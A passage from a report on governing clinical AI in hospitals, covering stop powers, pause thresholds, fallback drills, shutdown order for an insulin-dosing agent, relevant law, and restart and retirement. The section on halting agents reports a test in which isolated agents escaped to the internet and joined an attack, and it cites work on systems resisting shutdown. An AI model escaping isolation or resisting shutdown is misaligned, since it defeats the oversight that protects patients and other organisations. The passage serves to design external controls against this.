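Ignoring an output is ordinary clinical judgment and shouldn't require permission, but it becomes a problem when nearly everyone does it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023. Ignoring that many alerts is almost the same as shutting the system down, except that nobody has decided to do so. The alerts keep interrupting staff, and managers may still believe that they protect patients.

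Suspending the system on one ward helps when the cause might be local, such as a faulty monitor or a group of unusual patients. It also gives the people nearest the problem something to do besides filing a report. But the next ward may have the same fault without its staff knowing. A simple remedy is a rule that if a second ward suspends the system within 24 hours, the holder of the stop power must decide whether to stop it across the whole hospital.

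Any nurse, physician or pharmacist should be able to stop the insulin agent for just one patient, without stopping it for others. They should then be able to dose that patient from the written protocol and explain why later.

### What a written stop power contains

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In the Michigan case, the committee acted on what bedside nurses had seen, which is a good answer to the last question. A hospital must also decide who is told about the stop, how soon someone senior takes over, and what happens to a person who stops a system by mistake.

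The terms below are invented starting points. The triggers add to the automatic pauses that the hospital's monitoring limits already produce.

| Term | Reminder texter | Sepsis alert | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | System owner | Nursing supervisor on duty | Pharmacist on duty |
| Deputy | IT staff on call | Senior physician on call | Nursing supervisor on duty |
| Systems covered | The texter and any agent that answers its replies | The alert on every ward | The agent and its unfinished orders |
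| Triggers | Messages to the wrong patients | Results under the wrong patient's name, or more alerts than nurses can answer safely | Any dose that the pharmacist can't explain |
| Technical means | Block the account that sends messages | Hide the output and keep scoring | Withdraw permission to write orders |
| Told at once | Outpatient clinics | Every ward and the emergency department | Affected wards, treating physicians and the pharmacy |
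| Accountable executive takes over | Next working day | Within 12 hours | Within 4 hours |

The power to stop a system belongs to a role on the duty roster rather than to a particular person. A chief medical officer who works 50 hours a week is away about 70% of the time. That officer is still accountable for every pause of a clinical system, but whoever is on duty in the building at three in the morning has to be able to order one.

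*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) describes a model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The plan for the model named clinical owners who could stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised a safety concern. The paper also outlines an automatic safeguard that returns a model to its earlier version or to silent running when a safety measure crosses its limit. The case is partly illustrative, so it is better evidence that such a rule can be written than that it works.

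Silent running is the best way to pause the sepsis alert because it records what the alert would have done, which the hospital will need to know when it considers a restart. If the fault is a privacy breach or an intruder, silent running is the wrong method because the data feed has to stop too. IT should therefore prepare two clearly labelled switches, one that only silences the alert and one that also stops its data feed.

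The time limit applies to the holder's authority, not to the pause. After 12 hours, the nursing supervisor no longer has to defend the decision, because the chief medical officer has either adopted it or started the restart process. If nobody acts, the system stays off. If the pause expired automatically, a faulty alert could come back on because someone missed a phone call.

Telling the wards that an alert system is off is as important as switching it off, because nurses may otherwise be reassured by the lack of alerts. The notice should state what is off, when it was switched off, which procedure replaces it and when the next update will come. Someone on each ward should confirm that they have read it.

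### Whether anyone should be able to stop a system

Some hospitals let any employee halt work that seems unsafe, a practice called "stopping the line" after Toyota's factories, where a worker can stop production. Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, adopted the practice in 2002. Any staff member can raise a patient safety alert, and managers have to respond at once. The centre has reported more alerts and lower liability costs since then. It also reorganised much of its other work during that period and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in costs came from the alerts.

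The argument for extending this power to AI is that bedside staff see failures first. Michigan's nurses noticed the large number of alerts before anyone had published a count. A junior nurse who needs a supervisor's approval to stop a system may also decide that asking isn't worth the trouble.

However, the power to stop a system may go unused if everyone has it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston shortly before 5 a.m. in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Although a clinical team differs from strangers in a station, each nurse on a busy ward could likewise assume that someone else has called about an alert.

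Giving everyone the power to stop a system also leads to more mistaken shutdowns. If 600 nurses could each turn off the sepsis alert for the whole hospital, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so wrongly in a given month, the hospital would have about seven mistaken shutdowns a year. Each one would turn off the alert on wards where it was working.

The three levels in the table above settle most of this dispute. Anyone may stop the system for their own patient, the nurse in charge may stop it for the ward, and one named person on each shift must decide for the hospital. Anyone may call that person directly, and that person must then record an answer, even if it is to leave the system on. Staff who never get a reply will probably stop calling. Finlayson and colleagues say of reports in general that a clinician who raises a concern should hear that someone has noted it and, where appropriate,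 acted on it.

### One person to stop, two to restart

The HSCC's guide is unclear about how many people must approve a shutdown. Its responsibility table splits accountability for shutdowns between the security officer and the chief medical officer, which suggests that one officer can act. But its section on AI systems' credentials requires the ability to disable or pause a system to have "multi-party authorization for high-impact actions". Turning off a sepsis alert for a whole hospital is surely a high-impact action, so a cautious IT department could refuse to do it until a second officer agreed.

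Suppose each of two officers answers the phone within ten minutes 90% of the time, independently of the other. The hospital would then reach at least one of them in that time in 99% of emergencies (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), but both in only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both to agree to a stop would therefore leave a faulty insulin agent running for more than ten minutes in about one emergency in five, compared with one in a hundred if either could order it. The officers might also disagree, which would lengthen the delay.

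A two-person rule protects against a careless employee, or an attacker with a stolen login who wants to silence the alert. The guide's other safeguards cover much of that risk without the delay. These include strong authentication, logs that nobody can alter, and a design that defaults to a state safe for patients. An immediate notice to every ward would also expose a malicious shutdown within minutes.

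Restarting is different because the dangerous mistake is to act too soon. A two-hour delay while a second person reads the evidence does little harm if the fallback procedure works. The HSCC's rule therefore makes most sense for restarts. A hospital that adopts the guide should write that interpretation into its own policy, so that one person can stop a system but two people, one of them a clinician who didn't order the pause, must agree to restart it.

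Shutting down a base model that 12 products share may deserve an extra step. One person should still be able to do it, since an intruder could be using the model to reach patient records. But that person should have to contact a second officer within 30 minutes. The two can then restore any product that shows no sign of trouble and doesn't share the fault.

### How sure the holder has to be

Waiting for certainty harms patients if the system is faulty, and stopping at every doubt harms them if it is sound. A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be the probability that the system has a fault. Let H be the extra harm from running a faulty system instead of pausing it, and L the loss from pausing a sound one. Leaving the system on has an expected cost of p × H, and pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Pausing is better when

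p × H > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (H + L)

If running a faulty system is five times as harmful as pausing a sound one (H = 5, L = 1), the threshold for stopping is a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, that the system is faulty. Above that threshold, the person with the power to stop the system should do so even if it is probably fine.

H and L are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. If H is three times L, the threshold is 25%, and if H is ten times L, it is 9%. For an insulin agent whose faults could kill, H might be 50 times L, making the threshold 2%. For the texter, a mistaken pause and a day of wrong messages might be about equally bad, so the holder can wait until a fault is more likely than not.

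For the sepsis alert, the threshold depends mainly on the fallback procedure. Suppose nurses act on every correct alert and complete routine checks at the pilot's 60% rate. Of the 100 patients a month who have sepsis, they would promptly find 92 if the alert worked and 60 if it failed silently. If the alert were paused, the number would depend on how many checks nurses completed once they knew it was off.

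| Checks completed during a pause | Patients found promptly | Loss from pausing a sound alert (L) | Harm from running a failed one (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| 75% | 75 | 17 | 15 | 53% |
| 60% | 60 | 32 | 0 | Never worth pausing |

A good fallback procedure lets the supervisor stop the alert on a fairly slight suspicion. If the procedure is poor, patients are no better off during a pause than with the broken alert, so a hospital that neglects it weakens the supervisor's power to stop the alert, even if its written policy is clear.

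Estimating p is harder than it looks. Suppose the alert has a serious fault on 1% of days, and such a fault gives a 50% chance of more than 20 alerts in a day. In a hospital with busy and quiet seasons, a sound alert exceeds 20 on about 2.8% of days. After one such day, the probability of a fault is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.028) = 15%

That is just under the one-in-six threshold, so a hospital that uses the 5-to-1 ratio should investigate and leave the alert on. If a nurse then reports alerts on patients who are plainly well, and such reports are five times as likely when there is a fault than when there is not, the probability of a fault rises to about 47% and the holder should pause the alert.

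The clinicians and the analyst can do this arithmetic beforehand and turn it into a short list of triggers, because nobody will or should do it in the middle of the night. Whoever can stop the system also needs freedom to act on something that isn't on the list. Michigan's committee, for example, could hardly have listed a pandemic in advance.

The rule also shows why a hospital has to protect people who stop a system in good faith. At a threshold of 1/6, five of every six pauses ordered exactly at the threshold will turn out to be unnecessary. If a manager treats each of these as an error, staff will learn to wait until they are sure. The policy should promise that nobody will be disciplined for a stop they honestly believed was needed, with narrow exceptions such as sabotage or concealing what happened. The hospital can still review each unnecessary stop to improve the triggers.

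### Keeping the work going while the system is off

The HSCC requires a written fallback procedure for every AI system in clinical or critical work and a drill at least once a year, with more frequent drills for high and critical systems. Staff must show they can do the task. The hospital also needs enough people and equipment to continue by hand for a set period, and should estimate the effects of an outage lasting an hour, a day, three days or a week. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models lasted almost three weeks, so hospitals that depend on a base model should plan for longer than the guide suggests.

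A tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an outage, is permitted and inexpensive. Managers may discover that nobody knows where the insulin protocol is, but they won't learn whether nurses can still use it. For the insulin agent, a live drill could ask 20 nurses from different shifts, including nights and weekends, to work out doses for practice patients. If all 20 are right, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of its nurses would get such a case wrong. A perfect score is therefore less reassuring than it seems, which is a good reason to test more nurses and to have a second person check each dose during a real outage.

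Physicians' skills can fade quickly once they start working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The physicians, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study didn't assign patients at random, and other changes at the centres could account for some of the fall.

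Nurses who rarely calculate an insulin dose could plausibly lose the skill in the same way. A yearly drill would catch the loss late and do little to prevent it. Working without the system regularly, perhaps for one shift a month on each ward, keeps staff in practice and lets the hospital see what an unplanned pause would look like. The wards would need notice and extra staff the first few times. These shifts are less convenient, and the ward loses whatever benefit the system brings for a few hours, but they make every later pause safer.

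Stopping one system can disable others. The HSCC gives the example of a triage agent whose failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. Before launch, IT should list which other systems use each system's output, so that the person who stops the sepsis alert knows whether a bed-planning tool will keep using yesterday's scores without warning.

### Halting an agent partway through its work

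Hiding the sepsis alert is simple because the alert only displays information. Stopping the insulin agent at the wrong time could hurt someone because the agent changes orders. Suppose it raises a patient's dose by cancelling the old order and then writing a new one. If the stop takes effect between these steps, the patient has no insulin order, and the nurse may not notice until the next blood-sugar reading.

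Perez compares different kinds of stop, and the closest match here is a chemical plant. Anyone can stop an escalator in an instant, but an abrupt halt in a process plant can cause the very release that operators are trying to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order. A safe order for the insulin agent would be:

1. Withdraw its permission to write new orders.
2. Hold every order that it has written but no nurse has yet given.
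3. List all patients whose orders it changed in the last 24 hours, with the patients who now have no active order at the top.
4. Have a pharmacist or physician replace those orders from the written protocol, starting at the top of the list.
5. Save the agent's logs, settings and unfinished tasks before anyone tries to repair it.

Most of this procedure follows the HSCC's requirements for agents. A hospital must be able to interrupt a chain of actions, hold pending actions for a person to review and preserve the agent's state for investigators. It must also assign the procedure to named roles and test it every year. The guide also requires that the process not harm patients, which is why the third and fourth steps are included. The vendor can help by making the agent carry out the cancellation and the new order either together or not at all.

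The agent must not control the switch that stops it. If stopping the agent depends on a command that the agent carries out, the command may fail when the agent is malfunctioning, which is when the hospital needs it. The switch should instead make the record system refuse the agent's orders, whatever the agent does. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical AI, uses this arrangement, with an external circuit breaker as the kill switch. The HSCC adds that an agent must not be able to change its own permissions, create new credentials or edit its own instructions. It also forbids agents from working under shared human accounts. If an agent used one, blocking the agent could also lock nurses out of the record.

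An agent might also work around a stop. In a July 2026 test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. That company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez argues for controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, citing this case and theoretical results on why goal-directed systems may resist shutdown. A narrow dosing agent is much less likely to behave this way, but an external switch costs little more than an internal one and also works when software has crashed or is stuck in a loop, which is the more likely problem.

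Vendor-hosted agents are harder to stop because the hospital can't access the computers they run on. It can still revoke an agent's credentials and cut its data feed. IT should test both without the vendor's help, ideally at night, since having to call the vendor's support line could delay the stop.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to stop. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Under Article 26, a hospital that has "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. That wording sets a low standard of evidence, consistent with a threshold well below 50%. But Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when use may resume. A European hospital therefore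 needs its own written stop power too.

The duty doesn't yet apply to most clinical AI. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for AI in medical devices take effect in August 2027, but the EU has since moved to delay them to as late as August 2028. Hospitals in the EU should confirm which date applies to each system.

No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, according to Perez, although a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Only seven of the 40 laws, policies and other instruments he examined in several countries contain binding requirements to stop a system.

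Veterans' hospitals are a partial exception because federal agencies have to follow the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on AI. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses, which include diagnosis and treatment, and they must stop using systems that don't comply unless they have a waiver. But in January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that the veterans' health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools its staff use in patient care. Without one, the service might not learn that it had a reason to stop using a tool.

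Private hospitals mostly rely on clinicians' freedom to override an AI system's output. The HSCC calls evidence of that freedom critical to managing liability. Nebraska's policy bars AI from making the final decision in place of a clinician and gives patients the right to request human review of decisions that AI influenced. These rights protect one patient at a time, and only when someone sees the output before it takes effect. A nurse can overrule a sepsis alert, but an insulin agent that changes doses by itself may act before the nurse opens the chart.

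## Restarting a paused system or retiring it

Once a system is off and staff are using the fallback procedure, the hospital has to find out what went wrong and which patients it affected. It can then decide whether to restart the system or retire it.

### Finding the affected patients

IT staff should save the evidence before anyone attempts a repair, because a repair can overwrite it. For the sepsis alert, that evidence is the model version, the threshold, the incoming data and every score. If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital should ask the vendor in writing that day to keep its logs.

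The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to find out how long the system was faulty, which patients it affected and which clinical decisions relied on it. Suppose a fault cut the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 60% for 14 days. The invented hospital admitted about 770 patients in that time, 46 of them with sepsis. The alert caught about 28 of these instead of the 37 it would normally catch, so about nine more patients went without a warning because of the fault.

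At first nobody knows who the nine missed patients are. Nurses should check every patient still in hospital for sepsis the same day. An analyst can then run the saved data through the last working version of the alert and list the patients whom only that version flags. If one flag in four is correct, as usual, clinicians will have about 36 charts to read instead of 770. The hospital should phone anyone who went home untreated, and tell patients if the fault harmed them.

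This search works only if the hospital has recorded which patients each output concerned. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes a researcher who urges health systems to start tracking the people predictions affect.

The hospital may also have to report the incident under privacy law, state law or the FDA's rules on medical devices. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. The compliance officer should therefore not wait for the investigation to end before deciding whether to report.

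### Reviewing the failure

In the case review that Mui and colleagues proposed in September 2026, clinicians record what they saw, including the system's output, what a safe output would have been and how someone noticed the problem. Investigators add technical details such as the version and logs. If these are missing, the review still goes ahead, and the gap may count as a weakness for the hospital to fix. Each review should end with a correction, a deadline for it and a named person responsible.

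The body in charge must be independent of AI development and vendor relationships. It reports to the patient safety or quality committee and can assign corrections to clinical departments, IT and the vendor. At the invented hospital, the sepsis alert's sponsor and the staff who installed it should give evidence but not run the review. A small hospital whose only AI expert installed the system could borrow a reviewer from elsewhere.

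One of the proposal's test cases shows why reviewers should look beyond the model. A rheumatoid arthritis patient's pill bottle said to take methotrexate every day. Patients normally take it once a week for this disease, and daily doses can kill. The AI recommended refilling the prescription as printed. The suggested corrections include a fixed software rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills, both of which would help even if nobody could explain the model's mistake.

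The evidence for the method is thin because the two clinicians who tested it were among its authors and the cases were illustrations rather than real incidents.

### Conditions for a restart

Most of the conditions below are HSCC requirements that hospitals must meet before a system returns to use. This report adds the evidence column and the last row.

| Condition | Evidence for the sepsis alert |
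|---|---|
| Someone has found and fixed the cause | The laboratory feed was sending one result in the wrong units, and IT can reproduce the fault on the test copy |
| The system passes its original tests | It gives its old scores on the reference test set |
| It passes on data from the incident period | It catches at least 33 of the 46 sepsis cases |
| Clinicians have reviewed affected patients | They have read the listed charts and arranged any follow-up |
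| The hospital has reassessed the tier | The new score reflects how much staff relied on the alert |
| People other than the sponsor have agreed | The chief medical officer and a clinician who didn't order the pause have signed |

The test on incident data is necessary because older cases may not contain whatever set off the fault. An alert that has recovered its 80% sensitivity has a better than 90% chance of catching at least 33 of the 46 cases, while one still at 60% has about a 7% chance. If the repair was meant to restore the old version exactly, the hospital can apply a stricter test by requiring the repaired system to reproduce the old scores for all 770 patients.

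In the HSCC's responsibility table, the AI programme lead and the general counsel are accountable for retesting after an incident. Neither is necessarily a clinician, so the chief medical officer should be accountable for restarting a clinical system.

### When nobody finds the cause

Read literally, the HSCC's conditions would keep a system off forever if nobody could explain its failure. That is sensible for an insulin agent that changes doses by itself, but it may be too strict for a system that only gives advice.

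The cause may also lie outside the software. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found changes in their behavior even though the models and thresholds had stayed the same. So when a vendor says that nothing has changed, the hospital has reason to check its laboratories, record-keeping and staff habits.

If the search fails, a silent run can show whether the fault returns. If the fault strikes at random, once every T days on average, the chance that it stays away for t days is

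P = e^(−t/T)

The silent run has to last three times the average interval between occurrences of the fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. A fault that recurs every 40 days on average needs a 120-day run, and one that recurs once a year needs a three-year run, which is impractical.

A better option is a safeguard that works whatever caused the fault. For example, if the insulin agent once suggested ten times the right dose, the hospital can set the record system to reject any dose above the written maximum, then restart the agent with permission only to suggest doses. If no such safeguard exists, the hospital should retire the system.

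Every pause also needs a deadline for deciding what happens next. If the deadline passes without a decision, the system should stay off. But a system paused for years still costs money, may still receive patient data and could be switched on by mistake. A reasonable limit is 90 days with one extension, after which retirement begins.

### Grounds for retirement

The Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) allow AI to be used only if it has a measurable benefit over existing alternatives. Hospitals can apply the same test to systems they already run.

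| Ground | Evidence | Check before retiring |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable benefit | Treatment and outcomes are the same with and without it | Whether staff act on the output |
| Better alternative | Another system or method does better on the same patients | Whether it works for every patient group |
| Lost vendor support | No more security fixes, or no working base model | Whether anyone else can maintain it |
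| Changed practice | Clinicians now use a different test or treatment | Whether the vendor can retrain the model |
| Cost | Fees and staff time outweigh the benefit | Whether using it on fewer wards would help |
| Repeated pauses | Three unplanned pauses in a year | Whether they share a cause that someone can fix |

Published accounts of withdrawn clinical AI are rare, and few include numbers. One of the more informative is Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator meant to direct patients to the right level of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine in ten of its suggestions were for urgent or emergency care even though the patient had a better option. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced commercial AI for improving clinical documentation with a tool it built itself,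 because of security and privacy concerns. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was much harder to install than the vendor had said.

In *The pilot we killed*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry when accuracy levelled off near 80%. At that accuracy, about one entry in five is wrong, and staff have to check every entry to find the errors, so the tool may save little work.

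Hospitals retire some tools because their main vendor now offers the same thing. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes tools that patients ignored or that Epic made redundant, and its list includes AI fall cameras at Renown, a health system in Nevada. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) also describes Epic's AI as an alternative to adding another vendor. Dropping a separate product means one less contract to manage, but Epic's version may not work as well, so the hospital should first compare the two on the same patients.

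Misuse can also end access to a system. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US organisation blocked a decision-support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is a well-known failure. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* reports that several sites used it even though it gave unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Most of the other cases are executives' accounts of their own decisions. These accounts help explain why hospitals drop tools, but they are weak evidence of whether patients did better afterwards.

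### Who decides, and why weak tools survive

The chief medical officer should decide whether to retire a clinical system, and the chief information officer can make that decision for the reminder texter. At the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the AI oversight committee can recommend retirement but not order it. Sponsors should give evidence but not make the decision, since admitting that a system doesn't work may damage their reputation.

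The cost of a weak tool can be hard to see when it is split between budgets. The nursing budget covers the 960 hours a year that nurses spend on the sepsis alert, while IT pays the licence fee, so neither department sees the total. If the hospital has already paid for three years, keeping the alert may look free even though nurses still spend those hours on it.

A hospital might also keep a tool because it brings in more revenue, even if it doesn't help patients. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues that current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI encourage uses that are likely to raise the total cost of care.

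A hospital may also keep a disappointing system because it hopes the system will improve. At John Muir Health in California, some pilots had poor adoption or fell short of projections. The chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that the health system kept them because the vendors seemed to be improving the products in response to feedback. That can be a good reason to wait, but a vendor can always promise a better version, so the hospital should set a target for improvement and a date for meeting it.

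*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for this work is rare. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a summary of researchers' discussions, found few standard protocols for managing models over their lifetimes.

### Approvals that lapse

If an approval expires unless someone renews it, the system's supporters have to justify keeping it. With an open-ended approval, the burden of proof falls on critics who want the system retired, and they may have neither the data nor the time to make their case.

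Hu and Jiang propose time-limited approvals for AI-made patient videos that need continuing oversight. A major incident, a material change or a widening gap between patient groups would trigger an earlier review. The lowest-risk videos would need only disclosure and routine quality checks. The proposal is untested, but its division by risk would also suit other systems.

The obvious objection to annual renewal is the workload. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI systems, 25 of them in the high or critical tier. At 15 minutes each, renewing all 100 every year would take a committee more than two hours a month. Renewing only the 25 would take about half an hour a month, and department heads could renew the other systems when the contracts for them come up.

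Renewal can also become a formality, because owners will usually answer yes if the only question on the form is whether to continue. The owner should have to submit the past year's results alongside those in the promotion file, and name one thing that would get worse without the system.

The most serious objection to lapsing approvals is that a useful system could stop by accident. If the committee missed 4% of its 25 renewals a year, one important system would be switched off each year for no clinical reason. If the committee misses the date for the sepsis alert, the decision should therefore pass to the chief executive, who has 30 days to make it. The alert should return to a silent run only after that. With that protection, lapsing approvals are worth having for high and critical systems.

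### An accurate alert that changes nothing

Suppose the sepsis alert has been in routine use for a year and works as designed: it catches 80% of cases, and one alert in four is correct. The wards started using it in random order, so the hospital can compare 600 sepsis patients treated without the alert with 600 treated with it.

| Result | Without the alert | With the alert | Difference | Margin of error |
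|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within three hours | 360 (60%) | 366 (61%) | 1 point more | 5.5 points |
| Deaths in hospital | 60 (10%) | 59 (9.8%) | 0.2 points fewer | 3.4 points |

The figures for deaths are too imprecise to support a conclusion. The antibiotic figures are more useful because they show that the ten-point improvement the hospital had hoped for is very unlikely.

Before retiring the alert, the hospital should find out which step keeps patients from benefiting. In a typical month, the alert correctly flags 80 patients. Suppose 50 of them are already getting antibiotics when it fires, so it can help at most 30. Nurses promptly assess 25 of those, but only one gets antibiotics within three hours because of the alert. The delay comes after the nurses' assessment, when the other 24 wait for an on-call physician who covers six wards.

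A change in who responds might therefore help more than a better model. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals where a different Epic score alerted rapid response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk. The result is a good reason to try a similar response, though it doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives.

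The hospital could send its sepsis alerts to a rapid response team for a three-month trial covering about 300 sepsis patients. It would decide beforehand to keep the alert only if at least 70% of those patients get antibiotics within three hours. If the team reaches about half of the 25 patients in time, the true share will be about 72%, and the alert will have about an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. If nothing improves, the chance will be about 1 in 1,000.

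If the alert fails this test, the hospital should retire it. Keeping it would take 80 nursing hours a month to get one patient treated sooner, and nurses could spend those hours on more routine sepsis checks.

### Retirement step by step

For the sepsis alert, retirement could go as follows.

1. **Notice.** The chief medical officer tells every ward the date, the reason and what will replace the alert, at least 30 days ahead. IT also tells the owners of any software that uses the alert's scores.
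2. **Replacement workflow.** IT hides the alert for two weeks while extra staff watch for sepsis. Retirement goes ahead once nurses complete at least 90% of their routine checks without it.
3. **Records.** IT exports the logs, settings and test results before the vendor deletes anything.
4. **Access and data feeds.** IT closes the alert's accounts, cancels its credentials and the vendor's remote access, and cuts the data feeds. The vendor then confirms in writing that it has destroyed the remaining patient data.
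5. **Inventory.** The system owner marks the alert as retired, with the date, the reason and the location of the records.
6. **Check for copies.** IT looks for the alert on test computers, in backups and at affiliated clinics. For the next month it watches for attempts to use the closed accounts.

The hospital has to save the records before the vendor deletes patient data, which contracts commonly require when they end. The HSCC recommends keeping logs for as long as medical records if the output informed a clinical decision. For models used in clinical decisions, it recommends keeping training data at least until the deadline for malpractice claims has passed, or for the FDA's required period if that is longer. A hospital that bought its alert usually doesn't hold the training data, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep it.

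The final check prevents a retired model from returning to patient care, for example when IT restores a backup after a computer failure. Hiding a model's alerts isn't enough, because it can keep scoring patients in the background, as Epic's apparently did at Michigan.

The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, also recommends documenting the lessons learned. A short note on why the alert failed could stop another department from buying a similar product years later.

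### When a vendor forces the decision

A vendor can stop supporting a product, or a base-model company can shut down the model the product runs on. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a count of 22 base models retired by three companies, with a median lifespan of 16.4 months. At that rate of turnover, a hospital with 12 products built on base models would face about nine forced model changes a year.

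*When the Model Retires* (2026) lists the notice the companies promise. A hospital needs about 90 days to test a new model, but the vendor has to adapt its product first. The last column assumes the vendor needs 60 days for this.

| Model | Minimum notice | Time left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | Six months | About 120 days |
| OpenAI, specialised versions | Three months | About 30 days |
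| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | None |
| OpenAI or Google, preview | Two weeks | None |

Only the top row leaves enough time. Vendors can often start earlier, because Anthropic and Google also publish dates before which they won't shut down certain models. A hospital should refuse clinical products built on preview models.

When the notice is too short to test every product, the hospital should test the ones whose loss would hurt patients most and use fallback procedures for the rest. If the whole product is ending, the HSCC's recommended contract terms give the hospital a defined transition period, help with the move and the right to export its data.

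Before the shutdown date, IT should run the reference test set one last time and save the answers, because it may never be able to run the old model again. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years but doesn't require them to keep the model available. The hospital can compare the replacement's answers with the saved ones, which may also help investigators if a patient later turns out to have been harmed.
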